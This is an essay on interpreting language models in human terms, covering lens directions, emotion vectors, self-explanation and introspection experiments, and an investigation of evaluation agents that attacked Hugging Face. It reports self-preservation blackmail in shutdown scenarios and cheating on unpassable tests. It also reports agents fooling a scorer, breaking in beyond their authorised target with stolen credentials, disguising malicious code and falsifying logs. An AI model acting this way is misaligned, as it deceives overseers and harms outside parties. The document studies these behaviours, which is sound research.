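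One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

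The swap could have worked only because the "spider" direction contained a little of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier depth, by a median of about 17%, which suggests the model uses the animal to find the answer.

Another test shows more clearly that a name can predict something new. The researchers replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in the same way for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. By definition, the "China" direction makes the model more likely to say "China", but this doesn't imply that other parts of the network will use the direction to find China's capital. We would expect them to if the direction stands for China.

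Across 16 kinds of question, swaps like this ranked the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the directions for single words. The circles in Llama make the second possibility easy to imagine.

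### A passage the model calls French and continues in Spanish

The names led to wrong predictions in another experiment. The model received a Spanish passage with various tasks, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it processed the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
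| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after someone inserts a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The description "it thinks the passage is French" predicts the first four responses but not the last two. Someone who took the passage for French wouldn't continue it in Spanish or find a French sentence out of place. Results on eight passages were similar. The direction affects what the model reports and infers about the language, but other parts of the network evidently control which language it writes.

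The same split appeared when the model had to keep lines of text to a certain length. A swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer about a line's length from 46 to 65, but it didn't change where the model broke lines when it continued the text. Gurnee and colleagues compare such cases to blindsight, in which people with damage to part of their visual field can guess where an object is while reporting that they don't see it. Blindsight shows that people's reports can also differ from what they can do, so a concept from neurology may fit where the everyday one fails.

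A word can also appear on the lens's list when the model isn't representing that particular thing. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few more animals, it showed nearly the whole 80-word list, including animals the model had not yet reached. When the words in a list were unrelated, the lens showed at any one time only about six of those the model had already read. Gurnee and colleagues think that the model represents the category of animals rather than each animal, and that the lens can display the category only as individual animal names.

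The lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists it produces. Even a clear list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model combines these concepts, and Chalmers made the same point about attitudes.

### Whether "workspace" is the right name

Gurnee and colleagues also give the whole set of directions a human name, "global workspace". In global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read from. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that a version of this theory inspired much of the work.

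The theory predicts that when the evidence is ambiguous, one interpretation should win abruptly as it enters the workspace. This prediction doesn't depend on the lens. To test it, the researchers blended the input numbers for two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. The lens also began to give meaningful lists at about that depth.

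The result supports the comparison, but many systems, including thermostats, also switch sharply at a threshold. During a forward pass, information moves through the network's layers in one direction, without the loops that the theory says sustain a workspace in the brain. The researchers also haven't shown that the rest of the network consists of separate specialised processes, as the theory describes in the brain. They claim that the functions are similar, not that the model reproduces the brain's design.

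Millière and Rathkopf's warning applies here because the researchers took the properties they tested from accounts of human thought and built the lens to find what a model can put into words. Structure with no human counterpart would be hard to notice with this approach. There could be a lot of it, because the lens's directions account for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

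The researchers split the patterns for various concepts into a part that the lens could express in words, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and tried to change which one it named. Swapping the part the lens could express put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%. This shows that the part with human names, though small, is important for what the model reports. We learn little from this about what the unnamed part does in tasks that don't involve a report.

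Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited. They explain that Anthropic's report changed during their discussions with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the tests, but it makes the commentary less independent. Outsiders can't look inside Claude, though the blog post *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

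### Names for recognising a test

The lens can also suggest explanations of more complicated behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

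The description "it recognises a test" correctly predicted that removing the directions for "scenario", "experiment" and similar words would make blackmail more common. The directions alone imply only that the model would use those words less. However, removing them may have changed more than whether the model treated the situation as a test. The model also still refused to blackmail in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test can't be the only reason it normally refuses.

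### Emotion words

When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one, the lens showed "panic". This alone means only that the activations made the model more likely to output the word "panic". *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patterns with emotional names also affect what a model does.

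For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each word and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed the main kinds of variation that occur in emotionally neutral text. This produced one direction, or vector, for each word. Because the method starts from a list of words, it can't discover a state that people have no name for.

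The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user says he feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in later layers, although the user was still cheerful. The vector seems to have tracked the danger of the situation rather than the user's feelings.

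The vectors also resemble one another in much the way that human emotions do. The two main ways they differ correlate with people's ratings of how pleasant (0.81) and how intense (0.66) the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the emotion words alone might produce a similar arrangement. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that anything in the model works like an emotion.

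Steering, which adds a vector to the activations as the model runs, provides stronger evidence. The researchers used a blackmail scenario with an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too readily identified it as a test. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' usual size raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector also lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

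The same vectors affected how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it, both at 10% of the usual size. Making the same change with the "calm" vector lowered cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

"Desperate" is a useful name here because it predicts effects that played no part in how the researchers found the vector. The vector came from short stories, yet it made the model cut corners in programming, as we might expect of a desperate person. It didn't always do so by making the text sound desperate, since in one example the steered model cheated without any visible emotion in its reasoning. The vector plausibly has these effects because the model learned from human writing how desperate people behave and applies this to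 the assistant whose words it produces. Sofroniew and colleagues speak of "functional emotions", which they say needn't involve any feeling and may work quite differently from human emotions.

Other emotion words were less useful for predicting the effects of steering. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer. Steering slightly toward "angry" made it more common, but steering strongly made it rarer again, because the model exposed the executive's affair to the whole company instead of threatening him. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail. We can explain each result in human terms, for example by saying that sad people lack initiative or that rage spoils a plan. But if "sad" had increased blackmail, we could have said that sad people have less to lose. A result is weak evidence that an emotion word fits if we could have explained the opposite result equally well, so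 researchers need to write down what they expect before they steer.

People's emotions also usually last a while, and the researchers looked for something similar in the model. The vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current phrase, so the researchers trained a separate classifier to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state. They used dialogues in which the speaker might hide the emotion or talk about something else. Choosing among 15 emotions, the classifier was right between 71% and 83% of the time on four of the five kinds of dialogue and 39% of the time on the other. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues' labels, the classifier seems to have fitted only one collection of texts.

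Sofroniew and colleagues found something more fleeting than a mood. In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" vector was highly active while the model planned its threat, but its activity fell when the model later answered an email praising its work. They don't rule out a lasting state in some other form, since a transformer can use earlier text to recover an emotion when it becomes relevant.

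## Models' explanations of their own answers, checked against their internals

Asking a model how it reached an answer would be much easier than guessing names for its features and testing each one. Some older programs could explain their answers accurately. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, applied rules that people had written and could display the ones it had used to reach a conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, describes language models' self-explanations as a modern continuation of such efforts. But a language model has no written rules to display, so researchers have to check its explanation against what happens inside the network.

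### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues checked this on a simple sum. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced which features contributed to its answer, 95. They recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 to find out what it responds to. The features formed two parallel paths.

One path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 helps activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The researchers compare the features for pairs of endings to a lookup table, like the single-digit sums that many people know by heart. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest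 to 92 that ends in 5, and the researchers' diagram shows no step for carrying a 1.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't ask for a sum. In a list of scientific references, it helped the model predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. That year is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so it ends in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The researchers had found the feature in ordinary sums, so its effect here is good evidence that its name is right.

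They also asked the model for the sum in a conversation and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95, using the same features as before. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens to get 9.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to produce explanations like the many in its training text. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights in whatever way made correct sums more probable, and no text describes the resulting method. Neither kind of learning requires the explanation to match the method. The researchers traced how the model produced the answer 95 but not how it produced the explanation, so their account of the explanation is plausible but untested.

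### Where the explanation goes wrong

In Marr's terms, the explanation is acceptable at the computational level, because the model did add the two numbers, but mostly wrong at the algorithmic level. "I added the ones" roughly describes the path for the last digit, but the features on that path represent a sum ending in 5, not 15, so there is no 1 to carry. This difference affects which mistakes we should expect. Forgetting to carry always makes the answer too low, in this case 85, whereas if Claude's estimate of the size were badly off, the answer could just as well be too high, such as 105.

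The researchers asked how the model had got its answer, and it replied in the past tense that it had carried, so the reply is a false claim about what happened. The same explanation would be a good answer to a child who asked how to get 95, because carrying works. If the model had written these steps before it answered, it might have used them, as models sometimes use their reasoning traces, but here it wrote them afterward.

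The DeepSeek team described R1-Zero in human terms when it called a change in the model's traces an "aha moment". The model that added 36 and 59 described itself in human terms, which it had learned from people's explanations of their own sums. This makes the description harder to question, because a reader who already assumes that the model carries the one may take its reply as confirmation, although both the assumption and the reply come from the way people learn to add at school.

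### People who explain their own choices

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their behaviour and report plausible causes instead. In one study, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

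Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part, and asked what would influence someone in that situation. These observers gave much the same reasons as the participants had. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on shared ideas about what causes such behaviour. Claude's explanation of its sum fits this pattern, since someone who had never looked inside the model would probably also guess that it carries the 1.

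The comparison with human explanations is a reason not to call Claude's explanation a lie or conclude from it that the model is bad at arithmetic, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. It also works better for some human explanations than for others. An adult who adds 36 and 59 on paper and reports carrying a 1 is usually right, because she took the steps deliberately and can remember them. But she couldn't explain how she got 15 for 6 + 9. Claude produced 95 in a single forward pass, which is more like her recall of 15 than her work on paper.

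Psychologists call made-up explanations that people sincerely believe "confabulation", and many researchers now use the word for models. A shopper who is wrong about the stockings can still report a great deal about herself correctly. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour, though other people would have to observe it. Philosophers call this privileged access. If we apply the human category to Claude and say that it confabulated, we may assume that it has privileged access to other parts of its process and merely lacked it here. Researchers have tried to find out by experiment whether models have any such access.

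### What should count as introspection

Introspection is finding out about one's own states from the inside, but researchers disagree about what this should mean for a language model. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it gives information about the model's inner workings and is based on the model's internal activity at the time. The definition doesn't require self-knowledge to be immediate, though many philosophers have thought human introspection is.

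Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. They had models reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks the next token. A model can guess that its temperature is high if its text looks erratic, but so can anyone else who reads the text. The models were no better at predicting their own temperature than other models' temperatures. This is unsurprising because the program applies the temperature only after the network has computed its scores, so the network can learn about it only from the tokens picked. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

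The stricter definition is more useful for judging self-explanations. If an outsider could have produced the same explanation by guessing from human text, asking the model gave us no information we couldn't have got from someone else. The lightweight definition isn't unreasonable, though, since people also learn about themselves by watching what they do.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which Li Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. Each description had a label based on the model's own activations while it processed the text. After seeing some examples, the model could predict the labels of new descriptions. This does not establish that it could read its activations, because the labels largely reflected whether the action was wrong,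 and the model or an outsider could predict them by judging the action.

Singh and colleagues therefore based the labels on a pattern in the activations that was unrelated to right and wrong. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the experiment, a simple classifier given only the words of the input did at least as well as the model. These results show that the original experiment was not evidence that the model has access to its activations. They don't rule out such access, because a meaningless pattern may be harder for a model to report than a meaningful one.

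### Predicting its own answers

Another way to test for privileged access is to compare a model with an outsider that has the same evidence, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with observers. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward* with questions about what a model would do. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its text would be if it had to continue a sentence about the summits of a mountain. The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

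Models predicted their own behaviour poorly until researchers trained them on 30,000 examples of it. The researchers also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On sets of questions neither had seen in training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%), so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

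The researchers then trained GPT-4o to behave differently, without asking it any questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a network would first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", and then find the "u". A network can't compute a whole film review in one forward pass, so self-simulation would explain why the models couldn't predict whether a review they wrote would be positive, or predict other properties of long outputs.

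Self-simulation gives a model knowledge of its answers but not of how it reaches them. A model could correctly predict that it would answer 95 and still wrongly say that it carried a 1. Binder and colleagues tested something closer to a cause by training models to predict whether a question such as "Are you sure?" would make them change their answer. Llama no longer had an advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own behavior. It was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. People who ask a model to explain an answer usually want to know about this kind of influence.

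Comparisons between different models also have a possible flaw. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two work differently, not because Llama can introspect. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared each model with very similar ones, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. They tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion weights and gave them no special training.

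Like Hu and Frank, Song and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences and also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. Models' answers did match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but Song and colleagues found no further advantage when they compared a model's answers with its own probabilities. Most models did well by both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly on individual pairs of sentences.

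This is a strict test, because an advantage is hard to detect when two models agree on nearly everything. Models may also need training before they can use whatever access they have, as Binder and colleagues' models did. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model's answers about grammar come from the same knowledge as the sentences it writes.

### Concepts planted in the activations

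Guessing from human text doesn't help a model identify what is in its activations if researchers chose the content at random. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models this way. For example, he recorded a model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. This gave a pattern for "bread", which he could add to the activations in an unrelated conversation. There, he told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its "mind", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

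A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model with "bread" added to its activations tends to start writing about bread, and could then notice this in its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing added, it never reported a thought.

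Lindsey also tested whether the added patterns made the model more likely to say yes to anything. They didn't lead to more yeses on unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The model still failed in most trials. In one, he added the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Its successful reports also contained details he couldn't verify, such as how the thought felt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, adding a pattern raised the share of yeses from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

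*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, and found that the models often detected a change but could not identify it. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported a thought in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 3,542 (75%) were "apple". If the model could partly identify the added concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer.

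Even when the model names the right concept, it may not be introspecting. In the original design, the pattern for bread remains active while the model writes its reply and makes it more likely to mention bread, so the model can answer correctly even if it never recognised the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald added the pattern only while Qwen processed the prompt, Qwen reported a thought about as often as before but, for patterns added in the later layers, named the right concept much less often.

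Their controls also show that a yes can be weak evidence that Qwen detected anything. At many layers, adding a pattern made Qwen as likely to report that someone had injected a thought into another model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where this rarely happened. At one of these, with the strongest patterns, Qwen still reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so they conclude that it has some real ability to detect a disturbance. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice that something has happened and then make up what it was.

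Prompt wording can also hide what a model detects. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected added concepts only 0.3% of the time by default. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial that it can introspect is therefore no more trustworthy than its claim that it can.

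When asked which of nine concepts the researchers had added, the model also gave answers that contained 1.05 bits of information about the right one. Perfect answers would contain about 3.2 bits, and a model that could detect only that some concept had been added would give answers containing none. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues see this as evidence that the model can identify the concept. Lederman and Mahowald reply that adding a concept makes its name more probable whether or not the model recognises it, so the result doesn't settle the question.

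Singh and colleagues also tested whether models could distinguish added patterns from unusual prompts. In some trials, they left the activations alone and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which could tell normal trials from trials with an added pattern, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The models failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart even when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. They seem to have detected something odd without identifying it as a change to their activations. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Claude Opus 4.1 because only Anthropic has access to its activations.

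A model could pass this test without introspecting in the way people imagine. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be accurate, but like a smoke alarm, it would not examine its own state. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if the model first represents its state internally, and he acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of this. Such a rule could still be useful to people who monitor a model. They would learn that something unusual had happened, but not how the model had reached an answer such as 95.

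### Training models to describe their computations

If explanations are often wrong because nothing in training requires them to match the process that produced the answer, researchers could add that requirement. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran interventions on a model, recorded the results, and trained models to predict them. In one task, the model had to predict how copying in activations from another prompt would affect an answer. For example, the researchers might copy activations for "Rome" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" and see whether the answer changed to "Italy". In another, it had to predict how removing a hint would affect the answer to a multiple-choice question.

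The table shows how often the predictions were exactly right when the model they concerned was Qwen3-8B.

| Model making the prediction | Copying in activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the task | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen's predictions were nearly always wrong, which fits the evidence that models seldom mention the hints that influence them. Training made its predictions much more accurate. Qwen also did better than Llama with the same training, which Li and colleagues see as evidence of privileged access. But Llama may have been at a disadvantage because it works differently from Qwen, as Song, Mahowald and Hu would point out.

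A further task supports this suspicion. Li and colleagues trained models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to, and another language model rated how well each description matched an existing label. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, the earlier Llama 3 8B 77.0, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions 77.1, and Qwen3-8B 70.3. On this measure, close relatives described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as it did. Li and colleagues found that a model's success depended on how similar its activations were to those of Llama 3.1 8B. Because they inserted each feature's pattern directly into the describing model's input, the task tests whether a model can interpret a pattern it is given, not whether it can find the pattern in its own activity.

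A newer experiment found that models had no advantage in predicting their own responses. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and an instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how a model would respond to changed prompts. Each was trained on claims about itself and, in a separate run, on claims about the other. Training improved both models substantially, but each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that, according to recent work, models can do well on standard tests of describing internals without any access to those internals.

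If someone only wants a faithful explanation, a model's privileged access matters less than it seems to, because an outsider who has studied the model may be able to give one too. Privileged access would matter where outsiders have nothing to study, for example if a model could report an influence nobody had thought to test.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues did the most to keep models from guessing the right explanation. As Singh and colleagues describe the experiment, Plunkett's team trained models to make decisions in which each consideration had a randomly chosen weight. A model choosing between flats might have to give ceiling height three times as much weight as rent. The models could then report their weights accurately. They couldn't have learned these weights from human text, because nobody had written them down and most people would have guessed different ones. But the models may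 have stored facts about the weights during training and recalled them later, rather than observing themselves using the weights. To find out, researchers could intervene inside the network to change how much weight each consideration gets while a model makes a decision, and see whether its report changes too.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) builds interventions into training. It uses simple internal signals so researchers can check whether a report depends on the signal it describes. The parts of the network that detect anomalies also help report signals that arise without interference, which suggests that experiments with planted concepts may reveal something about normal operation. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access before such training.

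All this training needs correct descriptions, which come from the researchers' own methods. The labels that Li and colleagues used for Llama's features are short English phrases, some of them inaccurate. A model trained on them learns to describe itself in categories that people or other language models chose. To train Claude to report how it adds 36 and 59, researchers would first have to identify its two paths in many different sums and decide how to describe them. Claude would then learn their description of its arithmetic in place of the one taught in school, and they would still have to check whether it kept giving that description when its method changed.

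## Attributing motives to deployed agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents weren't working for customers, but they attacked another company's real systems. Nobody asked them to explain themselves. Investigators had records of their actions, their messages to each other and their reasoning traces. Such records show fairly directly what the agents did and wrote, but what they were trying to do is a matter of interpretation.

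The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent passes the test, rather than to steal answers.

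### Agents that already had the answers

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program with a specified weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken this way, so many agents had an impossible task. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files to it. About 700 took part in the attack.

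Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. An agent that wanted only the answer could have submitted it. But the agents had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check the record of each run and fail any agent that had cheated to get the flag. So they started several large projects to make cheating look legitimate, and the attack grew out of one. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. OpenAI wasn't actually using this check, so the flags alone would have been enough.

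These actions are the best evidence for METR's reading. Stolen flags would have added nothing, and many agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. The actions also justify saying that the agents "believed" something false about the scorer. That false belief, unlike the explanation that they were trying to pass, predicts that an agent with the right answer will keep working and warn others not to see theirs. The agents' final submissions would be a further check, but METR didn't examine them carefully.

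In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader said the agents had "confabulated" this scorer. The agents' conclusion was wrong but reasonable, and the reader withdrew the word after another replied that the benchmark's published code does include such a check.

### Reasons for joining

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model tagged every reason it found, so one agent could be counted under several reasons.

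| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the most common tags. The model also chose a main reason for each agent, which was learning about the scorer for about 60% of them and looking for solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the tags carefully. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason in a short summary of the report, but doesn't repeat these warnings.

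The counts also lack a comparison with agents that didn't join. Most of the activity on the board was already about fooling the evaluation, so almost any agent there might have mentioned the scorer, whether or not it joined. And over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined quickly. The tags therefore can't show that interest in the scorer led agents to join.

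Agents may have just joined in what the others were doing. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The model tagged few agents as helping others or following an assignment, but a trace may omit some of what influenced a decision, as the experiments with hints showed.

The agents that started the attack may also have had different reasons from those that joined later. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when one agent wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. JAN183411, an agent that later coordinated much of the attack, hoped to find logs from earlier agents and thought even failed attempts might contain new ideas. METR says agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. METR's conclusion about the scorer therefore describes the collective project better than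 it describes each agent's reasons.

### Accounts from OpenAI and the press

Earlier accounts gave a different motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* likewise described a break-in to steal solutions. Fortune also said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". METR later found that agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Saying that the agents didn't know is a claim about their state of mind, just as accusing them of malice is, though it may sound more cautious. The agents' traces are evidence against it.

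In a technical report published on the same day as METR's, OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. This broadly agrees with METR's account, because fooling the scorer is one way to pass an evaluation. But someone who reads that the agents wanted to "solve" their tasks will expect the agents to care whether a solution is genuine, whereas METR describes agents working hard to make cheating look genuine.

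OpenAI also uses the word "goal" in two ways. The technical report says the agents act "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Using one word for both can hide the conflict between an agent's goal of passing a test and the designers' goal of measuring what it can do.

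### An AI model as the reader

People read only a small part of the evidence. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI reader to review the case, and it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the submission. Avoiding the word "deceptive" made the account less accurate, since the agent seems to have chosen the description to make the code look harmless.

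METR couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Readers of METR's report see even less of the evidence, because OpenAI limited verbatim excerpts from the traces to 30. METR paraphrased other passages and marked those it wasn't sure it understood. The record of actions isn't wholly reliable either, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

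### Familiar words with unfamiliar uses

A reasoning trace can also mislead people who read it for themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's model o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in unusual ways in its traces. Someone who sees "illusions" in a trace may suspect a plan to deceive. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the word also appears in traces where the model has nobody to deceive.

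METR ran into similar problems. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. "Poisoned" described an agent that had seen its flag in a way it thought would disqualify it. When one agent asked another to accept "permadeath", it was asking the other to risk losing its target program, and with it almost any chance of passing. In another trace, an agent called an option "less suspicious". An AI reader concluded from the context that the agent was concerned with software that rejects malicious-looking content, although the phrase sounds like an attempt to avoid a person's attention.

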